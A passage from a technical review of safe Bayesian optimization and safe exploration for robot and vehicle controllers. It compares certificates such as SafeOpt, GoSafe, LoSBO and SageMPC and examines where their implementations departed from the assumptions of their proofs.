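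For this result at the sampled times, Lipschitz dynamics matter only because they make trajectories unique. To cover the time between samples, Rickard and colleagues also need numerical constants. They lower the permitted rate of increase by

Δt · F · (P · L_f + F · L_b),

where Δt is the longest gap between samples, F bounds the speed of the state, P bounds the slope of b and L_b limits how fast that slope changes. With Δt = 0.01, F = 2 and the other constants equal to 1, the permitted rate falls from 0.2 to 0.14. An underestimate of L_f can therefore still invalidate the certificate.

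The method requires training runs recorded in advance, some of which may be unsafe, so it is not a substitute for safe exploration. The risk ε applies to each run separately, so the total risk grows with the number of runs.

### Trying an uncertified policy

SafeOpt never finds a better region that lies beyond a band of unsafe settings. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) gets past this band by monitoring the robot's state while a controller runs, which SafeOpt does not do. A robot does not fail the moment it starts to run a bad controller, so the algorithm can intervene.

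Let G(a, x) be the lowest value of g along the trajectory that starts at x under policy a. GoSafe certifies pairs (a, x), using one Lipschitz constant for changes of policy and another, L_x, for changes of starting state. It first runs SafeOpt from the normal starting state. Then it runs certified policies from other starting states to learn where they work as backups. Finally, it tries policies outside the safe set and switches to a backup if the state reaches the border of the region where a backup is available.

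Because the dynamics are Lipschitz, the trajectory is continuous and cannot jump over this border. When the state reaches it, GoSafe looks up the nearest grid state, at most τ away, and picks a policy a′ for which G is at least L_x · τ there. G(a′, x) is then at least 0 at the actual state x. The future trajectory depends only on the current state and the policy, so the rest of the run is safe. If the state never reaches the border, the new policy has completed a safe run and joins the safe set, even if no chain of certified policies leads to it. GoSafe finds the best safe policy overall only if that policy's own trajectory stays away from the border.

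The proof assumes that G is Lipschitz in the starting state, which does not follow from Lipschitz dynamics. This assumption fails in the weak-motor example if the policy pushes towards the centre with strength 2|x|, up to the motor's limit of 0.5. A run from 0.5 stays at 0.5, but a run from 0.51 never comes back. G jumps between these two starting states, so no value of L_x is large enough. The assumption is reasonable only well inside the region where a backup policy works.

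Baumann and colleagues used GoSafe to tune two controller settings on a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a rotating arm. After 20 trials with SafeOpt and 100 trials from other starting states, the search found a second safe region with a slightly better optimum, without ever dropping the pole. They compared this with a standard method that only discourages unsafe choices. It found a similar optimum in both of its runs, taking 28 trials with 10 failures in one and 18 trials with 7 failures in the other.

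The theorem does not cover these runs. It assumes that the program monitors the state continuously, but the program received 50 measurements per second and switched when the lower bound on G fell below a fixed threshold. The program also used β = 3, which is about 1.7 standard deviations by the paper's formula, instead of the theoretical value. After an interrupted trial, it entered a constraint value of 0 into the Gaussian process without measuring it.

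### Backups from ordinary runs

GoSafe has to explore a grid of starting states, which becomes impractical beyond about three state variables. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) avoids the grid. If a run under a policy is safe, that policy is also a safe backup from every state the run visited. The program stores these states during ordinary SafeOpt trials, so it needs no extra experiments to collect them.

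They also replace continuous monitoring with a bound Ξ on how far the state can move between measurements. While the program tries an uncertified policy, it continues only if some stored state x_s, with policy a_s, satisfies

l(a_s) ≥ L_x · (d(x, x_s) + Ξ).

Here l(a_s) is the lower bound on G for a run from the normal starting state. Otherwise the program switches to the backup with the largest margin l(a_s) − L_x · d(x, x_s).

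Suppose L_x = 2, Ξ = 0.01, and a backup policy started from the stored state keeps a robot arm at least 0.10 metres from a wall. The arm then passes the test if it is within 0.04 of the stored state. If it is 0.035 away at one measurement and 0.045 away at the next, the program switches to the backup, which still keeps the arm at least 0.10 − 2 × 0.045 = 0.01 metres from the wall. In general, if the state passes the test at one measurement, the backup still works at the next, because the state has moved by at most Ξ. If the arm could actually move 0.02 between measurements, it might go from 0.04 to 0.06. The bound would then be −0.02, and the switch could come too late.

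This argument works for limits on the state, such as the distance to a wall. It fails for limits on totals, such as energy use, because the parts of a run before and after the switch could each stay within the limit while their sum exceeds it. Sukhija and colleagues exclude such constraints. Their stated assumption gives a Lipschitz constant only for changes of policy, although their proof also uses one for changes of state. The theory also treats each measured minimum as covering all future time, but real runs are finite, so a state recorded one second before the end of a run comes with evidence for only one more second of safety.

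Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a robot arm with seven joints. In a simulated reaching task with two separate safe regions, SafeOpt never left the first, while GoSafeOpt came within 0.007 of the best result from a grid search. Over 20 runs of 200 trials each, an average of 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe. All the failures occurred in its SafeOpt stage, not while it was trying uncertified policies. In a path-following task with seven state variables and four controller settings, GoSafeOpt had no failures. The method that only discourages unsafe choices averaged more than 15 unsafe trials.

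On the real arm, GoSafeOpt tuned three settings next to a wall in three runs of 50 trials each. It never violated the constraint, and it found a controller that followed the path more closely than the manufacturer's. These results show that the backups work on a fast machine with more state variables than GoSafe could handle. They are weaker evidence of a low failure rate, since 150 independent trials without a failure would still be compatible with a rate of about 2%.

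The team used a simulator to find ranges for the kernel settings, β, and the distance measure in the switching rule, then adjusted the settings on the arm. They say the theoretical assumptions are "hard to verify" in practice. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* proposes estimating the bound on the RKHS norm from data, with a statistical guarantee for the estimate.

### The certificates side by side

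In the table, "noise bound" means a bound on the noise in measurements of the unknown function. Every method that uses a Gaussian process also needs a suitable kernel.

| Certificate | What it certifies | What the designer must know | What the program checks | What breaks the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt (2015) | Options with g ≥ h | L for g, RKHS bound, noise bound, a safe option | l(x′) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some certified x′ | L, the RKHS bound or β too small |
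| SafeMDP (2016) | States with g ≥ h that the learner can reach and leave safely | As for SafeOpt, plus the dynamics | The SafeOpt test, a safe way in and a safe way back | As for SafeOpt, or moves with unexpected results |
| CoLSafe-MDP (2026) | As for SafeMDP | L for g, noise bound, dynamics, initial safe set | As for SafeMDP, with local averages | L or the noise bound too small, or moves with unexpected results |
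| Lyapunov grid test (2017) | A region of attraction | v, Lipschitz constants, RKHS bound, noise bound, a safe initial policy | A large enough decrease in v at each grid point | Constants or intervals too small, or no separate check near the goal |
| Return to S₀ (2019) | States from which the learner can return to S₀ | L_s, L_a, S₀ | Whether some action has all its possible outcomes in the safe set | Constants too small, noise, or landings between samples |
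| Hamilton–Jacobi value (2017) | States from which the controller can satisfy the constraint forever | A rough model and intervals for the disturbance | W(x) > 0 and, on the quadrotor, a local check of the model | Disturbances outside their intervals, solver error, or a jump in W |
| Barrier and Lyapunov grid test (2022) | A safe region of attraction | H up to the unknown term, v, Lipschitz constants, RKHS bound, noise bound | Both conditions, with margins, at each grid point | Constants too small, unchecked states in the true safe set, or the test near the goal |
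| Barrier from sampled runs (2025) | New runs up to time T, except for a share of at most ε | Random sample runs and, between samples, L_f and other bounds | The rise of b along the sample runs | A change in the distribution of starting states, or constants too small |
| GoSafe (2021) | Pairs of policy and starting state | Lipschitz constants for G, RKHS bound, noise bound, safe initial pairs | Whether the state has reached the border | Late detection, a jump in G, or intervals too narrow |
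| GoSafeOpt (2022) | Policies from one starting state, and backups along their trajectories | As for GoSafe with one starting state, plus Ξ | l(a_s) ≥ L_x · (d(x, x_s) + Ξ) for some stored backup | Ξ or L_x too small, intervals too narrow, or backups known to be safe only briefly |

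## 2024–2025: safety guarantees that implementations did not keep

The quadrotor, Mars and pendulum experiments fixed the multiplier β at 2, and GoSafe used 3. Fiedler and colleagues report that, to the best of their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the β from the proofs with a rule of thumb. The original SafeOpt paper does not report its exact settings, but they infer from its descriptions that it also used one.

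An engineer who can tolerate a few crashes may try β = 2 and adjust it after seeing what happens. SafeOpt is meant for problems in which even one violation is unacceptable, so β has to be right before the first trial.

### What a valid β requires

The schedule in the first SafeOpt theorem is too cautious to use. Later formulas contain the information term γ, which is difficult to compute. Fiedler and colleagues use a version that replaces γ with a quantity the program can calculate from its own data:

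β = B + (R/√λ) · √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

K is the matrix of kernel values between the points measured so far, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the noise variance that the Gaussian process assumes. As before, R measures the noise and B bounds the RKHS norm. SafeOpt with this β is called Real-β-SafeOpt, and it keeps the theorem's guarantee if the bound B is correct.

In most of their experiments, B is 10 and R, λ and δ are all 0.01. If k(x, x) = 1, the determinant after 20 trials is at most 101²⁰, so the second term is at most about 1. β is therefore mostly B and stays between 10 and about 11. A program that uses β = 2 on the same problem produces intervals less than a fifth as wide as the theorem requires.

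There are several exact formulas for the RKHS norm. One sums the function's frequency components, giving more weight to high frequencies. Others use the function's values at a set of points and approach the norm from below as more points are added. None of them gives an engineer a way to calculate B from what they might know about a machine.

The norm can be hard to judge from a function's graph. A function with 100 kernel-shaped bumps, far apart, has ten times the norm of a single bump, although its steepest slope is the same. The norm also depends on the width of the bump relative to the kernel. With the common Gaussian kernel, a bump 25% narrower than the kernel has norm 1.26. A bump 30% narrower has infinite norm, so no B is large enough, although its steepest slope is only 43% greater than that of a bump as wide as the kernel.

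### How often the shortcuts fail

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the confidence intervals separately from SafeOpt. They generated 100 functions with an RKHS norm of exactly 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets of 100 measurements from each. On average, the band μ ± 2σ failed to contain the whole function for 27% of the data sets. This failure rate had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across functions, which suggests that the band nearly always failed for some functions and rarely for others. All the measurements came from one quarter of the input range on which they checked the band, so some of the failures may have been far from any data, where SafeOpt would not have certified anything.

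They then ran SafeOpt itself, with 20 trials per run and 10,000 runs on each of 100 functions. The safety threshold was slightly below each function's average. In the table, a final performance of 100% means the algorithm found the best setting overall.

| What SafeOpt used | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation | Violations on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
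| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Computed β, B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Computed β, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| Computed β, B = 20 (too large) | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |

The paper's discussion leads with the figures for the worst function, 2,862 and 1,338 failures in 10,000 runs. The averages are much lower, but even 3.95% is far above the 1% that a guarantee with δ = 0.01 would allow. These rates come from functions for which β = 2 is known to be much too small, so they are weak evidence of the risk in any particular robot experiment.

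An engineer cannot simply pick a huge B. In the last two rows, even the correct value kept 30% of the runs from starting, and doubling it raised that share to 68%.

A correct norm bound does not help if the kernel is wrong. In another test, the Gaussian process used a lengthscale four times longer than the true one. According to the paper, Real-β-SafeOpt then violated the constraint in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) on the worst function. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because the average rate cannot exceed the worst, but either rate would be unacceptable.

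### Certifying with a slope and a noise bound

In SafeOpt, the Gaussian process helps decide both what is safe and what to try next. Fiedler and colleagues take the first job away from it in LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization. Certification depends only on L and a limit E on the size of the noise. After a reading y at x′, the algorithm adds every x for which

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

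Suppose the reading is 1.0, the noise is at most E = 0.1, the safety threshold is 0 and the Lipschitz constant L is 2. The true value is at least 0.9, so every point within 0.9/2 = 0.45 is safe. The calculation does not use the kernel, β or B. If L and E are correct, the result is certain, and the user can change β or refit the kernel during a run without compromising safety.

Repeated measurements can still help LoSBO, even though it does not average readings as CoLSafe-MDP does, because the safe set keeps every point that an earlier reading certified. If the true value is 1.0, readings range from 0.9 to 1.1. A reading of 0.9 certifies a radius of 0.4, and a reading of 1.1 certifies 0.5, the same radius as a noiseless measurement.

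E must be a true bound on the measurement noise, but Gaussian noise is unbounded. With a standard deviation of 0.05, about 2.3% of readings would be more than 0.1 too high.

Even with a valid E, a safe setting can look unsafe. If its true value is 0.05, the sensor may show −0.05, and an operator may stop the machine unnecessarily. Doubling E avoids these false alarms. In the example, this shrinks the radius to 0.4, but every newly certified setting then has a true value of at least 0.1, so its reading cannot be negative.

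LoSBO has not been proven to eventually explore everything it could. If the Gaussian process underestimates the values at the edge of the safe set, the algorithm may miss the expanders there and stop early. Fiedler and colleagues suspect this can happen but never saw it in their experiments.

On the functions in the table, LoSBO had no violations, failed to get started in 0.018% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.90%. It beat Real-β-SafeOpt, even though Real-β-SafeOpt had the correct norm. LoSBO chose its trials with β = 2, which makes exploration bolder, and a wrong β could no longer cause a violation.

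However, both algorithms used a Lipschitz constant L that no real user would have. The program calculated the steepest slope of the true function on a fine grid and added 10%. The absence of violations therefore confirms that the proof works when L is valid, but doesn't show whether anyone could have found L without already knowing the function.

The simple shape of LoSBO's safe set also makes larger problems manageable. Each reading certifies a ball of settings as safe, so an ordinary optimiser can search inside each ball without a grid of all settings. Fiedler and colleagues call this version LoS-GP-UCB and ran it on test functions with up to ten inputs.

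### Tuning a car

*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* extends LoSBO to several constraints, each with its own L and E, and uses it to tune the steering controller of a self-driving car. The car drove laps of a closed track, at about 55 kilometres per hour on the straights, and had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path. On one straight, the software fed the controller a false position error of 1 metre, and the car's turning rate afterwards had to stay below 0.2 radians per second. This second constraint rules out controllers that follow bends closely but oscillate on the straights.

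The team scaled each controller parameter to run from 0 to 1. In the simulations, they used L = 10 and E = 0.1 for the first constraint. A setting that keeps the car within 1 metre of its path has a margin of 1 metre, so for this constraint alone, it certifies settings up to (1 − 0.1)/10 = 0.09 away.

Implementations of the method should follow the proof rather than the published definition of the safe set. The definition combines the latest reading with the distance from any certified setting, so taken literally, a good reading at one setting would certify the neighbours of every other certified setting. The proof correctly uses the distance from the setting that produced the reading.

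In 100 simulated runs per experiment, neither the new algorithm nor the version of SafeOpt for several constraints violated a limit, so the simulations give no evidence that LoSBO was safer for this controller. But it found better settings when it tuned two or three parameters and could choose the next trial before the last result arrived. Being able to choose early matters on a track, where stopping after every lap is impractical.

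On the real car, tuning one parameter over 15 trials improved the performance measure by 70%. The team then started from a safe setting found in that stage and tuned all three parameters over 13 trials, for a further improvement of about 28%. The car violated no constraints in either stage.

Faults in the communication protocol corrupted some measurements during these drives. The team takes the outcome as a sign of robustness, but the theorem covers corrupted measurements only if their errors stay within E. The Lipschitz constants came from expert knowledge and simulation. For the turning-rate constraint, the team used L = 1.5 on the car, half the value in the simulation study. Twenty-eight trials without a violation are encouraging, but they cannot show that 1.5 is large enough.

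### Estimating the norm from data

In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) kept the RKHS norm and tried to learn it during the run, objecting that the constants LoSBO needs are usually unknown as well. An algorithm can compute the norm of the Gaussian process's prediction, but this value approaches the true norm from below as data accumulate.

Their algorithm therefore generates many random functions that fit the measurements but differ elsewhere. It calculates each function's norm and requires B to be at least the average plus a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 functions whose norms span a range of 10, and a 1% chance of error, the margin is only about 0.5. The guarantee depends much more on an assumption the program cannot check, namely that the average norm over infinitely many such functions is at least the real function's norm.

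Its successor, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, assumes instead that the real function's norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the generated norms. If so, a value near the top of the generated norms will probably exceed the real norm. With the settings in the experiments, the program can discard nearly 80 of the largest of the 1,000 generated norms and use the next largest as B.

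Under the safety theorem, all trials are safe with probability at least (1 − γ)(1 − δ), and this bound holds with confidence 1 − κ. Here γ is the accepted chance that B is too small, and κ allows for an unlucky sample of random functions. The experiments used γ = 0.1 and κ = δ = 0.01, so even when the theorem applies, it allows about an 11% chance of a violation during a run.

The assumption is strong because the function that describes a real machine is fixed, not drawn from the program's generator. The paper acknowledges that the assumption amounts to access to nature's distribution and in effect imposes a prior belief about the function.

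In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the method underestimated the norm only twice. But the test functions and the generated ones were both sums of randomly placed kernel bumps, so the experiment nearly satisfied the assumption by design. The method also improved controllers in six simulated systems without violating the constraint, while SafeOpt with a small guess for the norm often violated it. On a real Furuta pendulum, the method tuned two controller settings in 30 safe trials.

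Part of this success comes from using separate norms for small boxes around the measurements. The paper illustrates why with a system whose state is multiplied by a constant a at every step. With a = 0.9999, the state slowly shrinks to zero, but with a = 1.0001 it grows about 22,000-fold in 100,000 steps. A norm that covers both settings has to be very large, although a safe learner should never try the second one. A Lipschitz constant that must hold for all settings has the same problem, so LoSBO could also benefit from local constants.

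Researchers from the two camps have since worked together on the norm. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, fit smooth curves through more and more measurements. As measurements are added, the curve's norm rises towards the true function's norm, and for sufficiently smooth functions, theory predicts how quickly the gap closes. They use this rate to estimate the true function's norm.

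The estimates were very close for functions with known norms. Wenzel and colleagues say that their upper estimate always exceeded the true value, but for a sine wave with norm 4.49880, they report an upper estimate of 4.49873. The error hardly matters in practice, but it shows that the upper estimate is not a guaranteed bound. They call the algorithms heuristic to some extent, because the theory describes what happens as the measurements become infinitely dense.

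The method also needs noise-free measurements throughout the domain, up to 513 for functions of one variable and 6,561 for functions of two. A robot that must avoid part of the domain cannot collect all of these measurements. An engineer who is replacing a slow control program with a fast approximation can collect them safely by running the slow program on a computer.

### Who supplies L?

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* objects that estimating L is about as difficult as estimating an RKHS norm. The best-known statistical method dates from 1996 and uses extreme value theory, which deals with the largest values in random samples. Yang and colleagues suggest it for finding the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics from recorded transitions:

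1. Draw n random pairs of transitions. For each pair, divide the distance between the next states by the distance between the state-action pairs, and keep the largest of the n ratios.
2. Repeat this m times to get m largest ratios.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to them. This distribution has an upper limit, given by its location parameter, and the fitted limit is the estimate of L.

The estimate can be higher than every slope in the data, which is its advantage over taking the steepest one. *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022) explains why the reverse Weibull distribution is used. If the largest values settle into a limiting distribution as n grows, it must belong to one of three families, and only the reverse Weibull family has an upper limit, as the slopes of a Lipschitz function do. This argument is incomplete, because the largest values of a bounded quantity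 can also follow one of the other families if values near the limit are extremely rare. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* therefore tests whether the reverse Weibull distribution fits before using the estimate. Passing the test shows only that the sampled slopes are consistent with that distribution.

No analysis of the samples can reveal a steep region that all of them missed. Suppose g equals 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, except for a V-shaped dip to −1 that is 0.002 wide. The sides of the dip have a slope of 2,000. There is an 82% chance that a hundred random measurements all miss the dip, in which case every observed slope is zero. More measurements would probably find this dip, but they could miss a narrower one.

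*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) adds that a learner can estimate a lower confidence bound on the Lipschitz constant L without sampling every input, but not an upper bound. The RKHS norm is no easier to bound from data alone, since a dip in the function between measurements can increase it too.

Estimators with guarantees therefore need assumptions that exclude such dips. *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) works out how many samples any method needs under mild assumptions, and gives an estimator that converges to L even with noisy data. The number of samples can still be a problem, because estimating L gets harder as the number of input dimensions grows, as *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) shows. For example, a random sample has about a 3% chance of landing in a round dip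 of radius 0.1 in a unit square, but only about a 1 in 190,000 chance in a six-dimensional unit cube.

Restricting the samples to safe ones can also bias the estimate. If the robot in the mud from 2019 had recorded only jumps of up to 3, the constant estimated from its data would be at most 1.5 instead of 3, and recording more short jumps would increase confidence in the wrong estimate.

The remaining sources for the Lipschitz constant L are physical knowledge and simulation, which *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* recommends. Physics sometimes gives a firm bound. If a heater warms a kilogram of well-mixed water for 100 seconds, each additional watt supplies 100 joules, which can raise the final temperature by at most 0.024 degrees Celsius. Heat losses can only reduce this effect, so 0.024 degrees per watt is a valid L, even for untested heater settings.

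For a car's steering controller, no such simple law connects the parameters to the largest distance from the path, so a simulator is the more likely source. But the simulator's slope may not hold for the real car, because even if the simulator's predictions are always within 0.1 of the truth, the real function could have small, steep ripples that the simulator lacks.

A bound e on the simulator's error would still be enough if the learner allows for it in the safety margin. Since the simulator can be wrong by up to e at both settings, the real values can differ by at most L · d(x, x′) + 2e, where L is now the simulator's constant. In the LoSBO example, with L = 2 and e = 0.1, the certified radius falls from 0.45 to (0.9 − 0.2)/2 = 0.35. The engineer then has to justify e, including for settings that nobody has tested on the real car.

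## 2024–2026: proofs that exploration reaches everything safely reachable

A learner that never leaves its initial safe set is safe, but it learns nothing about the rest of the system. The work in this section aims to guarantee that the learner stays safe and also discovers, within a finite time, everything that a safe learner could, up to a tolerance ε.

SafeOpt and SafeMDP guarantee that exploration reaches everything safely reachable when the set of options or states is finite. The 2017 Lyapunov method gives such a guarantee relative to an oracle, but only if the learner can get to any state it chooses to measure, whereas a real vehicle has to drive to that state through a continuous space and come back.

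### SageMPC: known dynamics, unknown terrain

In SageMPC, the learner knows the dynamics but not the safety function g, which must stay at or above zero. A Gaussian process gives an interval [l(x), u(x)] for g at every state, and the learner intersects it with earlier intervals, as in SafeOpt. The pessimistic set contains the states with l(x) ≥ 0, and the optimistic set those with u(x) ≥ 0. The proof uses a slightly smaller optimistic set, with u(x) ≥ ε.

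The learner may measure at any state it can safely visit where

u(x) − l(x) ≥ ε.

SafeOpt and SafeMDP always choose the candidate with the widest interval, which could send a vehicle back and forth across the map. Prajapat and colleagues prove that this is unnecessary. Each measurement that follows their rule adds at least ε² to the sum of the squared interval widths. After n measurements, this sum is at most C β_n γ_n, where √β_n is the number of standard deviations in the intervals, γ_n is the information term from earlier sections, and C = 8/log(1 + 1/σ²) depends on the noise σ. Therefore

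n ε² ≤ C β_n γ_n.

If the kernel is smooth enough, the right-hand side grows more slowly than n, so the inequality must eventually fail, and the learner runs out of states with wide intervals and stops before it does. The largest n that satisfies the inequality, n*, does not depend on how finely the space is divided, whereas SafeOpt's bound grows with the number of options.

### Getting there and back

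The learner needs a safe set X_n to return to, which can be as small as a single parking position. X_n must lie inside the pessimistic set and never shrink. The vehicle must be able to stay in X_n indefinitely and to travel safely between any two states in it within a time T_c.

A state is reachable and returnable if the vehicle can start in X_n, pass through that state and end in X_n after a time T, without leaving the pessimistic set. On a finite grid, SafeMDP builds the corresponding set with its returnability operator. SageMPC instead searches for one suitable trajectory at a time, a standard optimal control problem, without building the set. Each round takes at most T + T_c, so exploration ends within n*(T + T_c), whereas the SafeMDP theorem gives no such time limit.

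When the learner stops, it has certified every state that the vehicle could visit on a round trip with g ≥ ε throughout. With high probability, all the states it has certified can be visited on a safe round trip. For example, suppose g is at least 0.3 along a corridor except at one spot, where it dips to 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the learner may stop at the dip, although the vehicle could pass it safely. With ε = 0.04, the learner must continue past the dip, but the bound on the number of measurements is at least six times as large. Yang and colleagues later defined the limit of exploration as an equilibrium instead.

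Suppose, for contradiction, that the learner has stopped but has not certified some round trip with g ≥ ε. This trip starts inside the certified region and must cross its edge. At the edge, l = 0 and u ≥ g ≥ ε, so the interval between l and u is at least ε wide, and the learner would have measured there instead of stopping. The learner therefore only needs to measure near the edge.

The vehicle must be able to reach that edge and return. The paper's counterexample is a pendulum that can only rotate anticlockwise and can no longer turn back once it is close enough to detect an obstacle. To exclude such systems, the theorem requires every boundary of the returnable set to come either from the edge of the pessimistic set or from limits that would apply even without unknown hazards. A further assumption excludes oddly shaped sets, such as two regions that touch at a single point.

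Prajapat and colleagues show that the boundary condition holds for systems that can make small corrections in every direction, which they say include cars and drones. However, their proof does not limit the inputs, and with limited braking the condition fails as written. For example, a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop from 4 metres per second. If it is travelling at that speed 1 metre from the edge of the known region, its combination of position and speed is on the boundary of the returnable set, although its position is inside the pessimistic set. They suggest treating the inputs as extra state variables, but this does not move the boundary. The conclusion can still hold for a car, because it can approach the edge slowly and measure there.

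### What the Lipschitz bound adds

SageMPC can stay safe without a Lipschitz constant for g. Its safety relies on the Gaussian process intervals, which depend on the bound B on the RKHS norm. The kernel still makes g continuous and, together with B, limits its slope. With a Gaussian kernel of length scale 0.5, for instance, a function with a norm of at most 2 cannot have a slope greater than 2/0.5 = 4. The dynamics must also be Lipschitz, but only so that each plan has exactly one outcome, and SageMPC doesn't require the value of that constant.

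A designer who also knows a Lipschitz constant L for g can enlarge the pessimistic set with the SafeOpt test. Suppose the Gaussian process alone certifies positions up to 2.1, l is 0.6 at position 2, and L = 2. The SafeOpt test then certifies positions up to 2 + 0.6/2 = 2.3. Prajapat and colleagues call the returnable states between 2.1 and 2.3 expanders, and the learner measures only there. They prove that exploration is still complete, although safety now also depends on L.

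### The simulated car

A car that only has to reach a destination doesn't need to explore everything. SageMPC therefore looks for the best stopping place in the optimistic set and takes measurements near it. After each measurement, it plans again from the car's current position instead of returning to X_n first, but it always keeps a certified way back. Control engineers call this kind of repeated short-range planning model predictive control. If no informative state is within reach, the car returns to X_n and searches from there, though it rarely had to in the simulations. SageMPC stops exploring when the best certified stopping place is at least as good as the best one in the optimistic set.

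Prajapat and colleagues first ran 40 simulations with a simple wheeled robot in 10 random environments. All versions of the algorithm explored as far as they safely could. The version with the Lipschitz bound finished soonest, but it used the true Lipschitz constant, as in the LoSBO experiments.

They then simulated a car in three environments. In one, the car found its way through scattered obstacles. In another, a large obstacle blocked the way, and the car explored almost the whole area and took 146 measurements before getting around it. In the third, the goal itself was unsafe, and the car stopped at the best place it could safely reach. The car never violated the constraint. The slowest planning problem took 0.26 seconds to solve.

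These runs used a growing set X_n that contained every known safe place where the car could stand still. The car could return to X_n by braking, so its plans needed only 25 steps, compared with 80 for the wheeled robot, which had to plan a way back to its starting point.

The program differed from the theorem in three ways. It fixed β at 3, as GoSafe did, instead of using the theoretical value. It also did not intersect the intervals with earlier ones, so a new measurement could lower l along the planned way back. The proof that a certified plan always exists relies on l never falling. Finally, the program checked the constraint only at the planned points. Checking it between them would require a margin like the one for straight steps in Shinde and colleagues' work.

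Completeness depends on the optimiser. The theorem assumes that the learner finds an informative state whenever one exists, but the program improves a plan step by step and can miss one. Exploration may then stop too early, though this does not make it unsafe.

### When the learner cannot steer exactly

When the dynamics are unknown, the learner may not reach the state where it planned to measure. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, prove that it still gains information. If the system follows the plan closely, it gets near the informative state. If it strays far, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the learner has just collected data there.

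Here the constraints are known, and a Gaussian process describes the dynamics. The learner treats every model within the intervals as plausible. It may use a policy only if, under every plausible model and every noise sequence, the system satisfies the constraints for H steps and ends in a safe set X_n. Among these pessimistically safe policies, it looks for one that passes through an informative state under at least one plausible model.

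To make the argument precise, let e_h be the distance between the planned and actual states after h steps, and let η bound the noise. Suppose the intervals along the actual path are all narrower than ε_c. Then

e_{h+1} ≤ (L + L_w) · e_h + ε_c + η,

where L is a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics under the policy, and L_w limits how quickly the interval width changes between states. Adding this up over the run gives

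e_h ≤ S · (ε_c + η), where S = 1 + (L + L_w) + … + (L + L_w)^(H−1).

If the learner plans to visit a state where the interval is at least

ε_d = ε_c + L_w · S · (ε_c + η)

wide, then the interval at the corresponding actual state must be at least ε_c wide. This contradicts the assumption, so every run produces at least one informative measurement.

The designer must know Lipschitz constants for this method, but they serve a different purpose than in the 2017 method. Setting L too small can make exploration stop early but does not make a policy unsafe, because safety depends only on the set of plausible models, and therefore on the RKHS bound.

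### How long exploration takes

The number of runs is at most the largest n for which

n/(β_n γ_n) ≤ 8H / (ε_c² · log(1 + H/σ²)),

and the number of time steps is at most H times as large. At the end, the learner has certified every policy that is safe with a margin of ε and connected to the initial ones through other such policies, apart from a short extra manoeuvre inside X_n. Safe policies that lie beyond a band of unsafe ones remain out of reach, as in SafeOpt.

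The bound depends on ε_c, which may have to be far smaller than ε. Under the equations of the paper's pendulum simulation, a difference between two states can grow by up to 15% per step, or about 70-fold over the 31-step horizon. Even if L_w were negligible, ε would have to be about 1,900 times ε_c. Setting ε to 0.1 would then require learning the dynamics to within about 0.00005, and the bound on the number of runs grows at least as fast as 1/ε_c². Noise also sets a minimum value for ε that more data cannot lower.

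Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis depends exponentially on the horizon when L is greater than 1. They also prove a lower bound on the number of measurements that any algorithm needs. For the Gaussian kernel, this lower bound and their own upper bound both grow as 1/ε² times a power of log(1/ε), with different powers. The lower bound does not show that the exponential dependence is unavoidable, because it comes from a problem in which the next state depends only on the action, so errors cannot build up.

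The safe set must meet strict conditions. The designer needs a controller that keeps the system inside the set with a margin of ε, whichever plausible model is true. Under each plausible model, it must also be possible to steer the system between any two states in the set without leaving it. The set may grow but not shrink. For a drone, the set might contain states close to hovering.

SageDynX, a version of the algorithm for maximising rewards, compares the highest reward under any plausible model with the reward it can already guarantee. It stops when the two are close, even if much of the system is still unexplored. The proof also assumes that the learner's model already predicts the effect of every permitted action inside the safe set to within ε_c. In the pendulum example, the initial model must be accurate to 0.00005 there. The result covers only rewards over a finite horizon.

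### Drone and racing simulations

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on a simulated drone with six state variables, which followed a heart-shaped path in wind, and a simulated car with four, which drove around an oval track. They compared it with a controller that did not learn and with one that spent the first 500 or 1,000 steps exploring, and measured how far each strayed from the path of a controller that knew the true dynamics. SageDynX's total deviation, averaged over 10 random seeds, was about a tenth of the others', and it violated no constraints. For the car, computing a control sequence took about 32 milliseconds, within its 60-millisecond time step.

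The comparison is good evidence for learning only what the task requires, but it is a weaker test of safe exploration from little knowledge. The terms in the models were already known, 21 for the drone and 9 for the car, and only their coefficients were unknown. The drone's initial data also came from a grid across the whole permitted range of states and inputs, which a real drone could hardly have collected safely.

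The program also checks only 15 randomly drawn models, rather than every plausible one, and finds a single sequence of actions that is safe for all of them. For a fixed plan whose worst sample just touches the edge of the track, the real car has a 1 in 16 chance of going off the track, even if the statistical model is perfect. Frequent replanning should reduce this risk, but choosing the plan to suit those 15 samples increases it. Related theory allows a finite number of samples if the program also tightens the constraints. The experiments skipped the tightening and adjusted the number of samples instead.

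### Random disturbances

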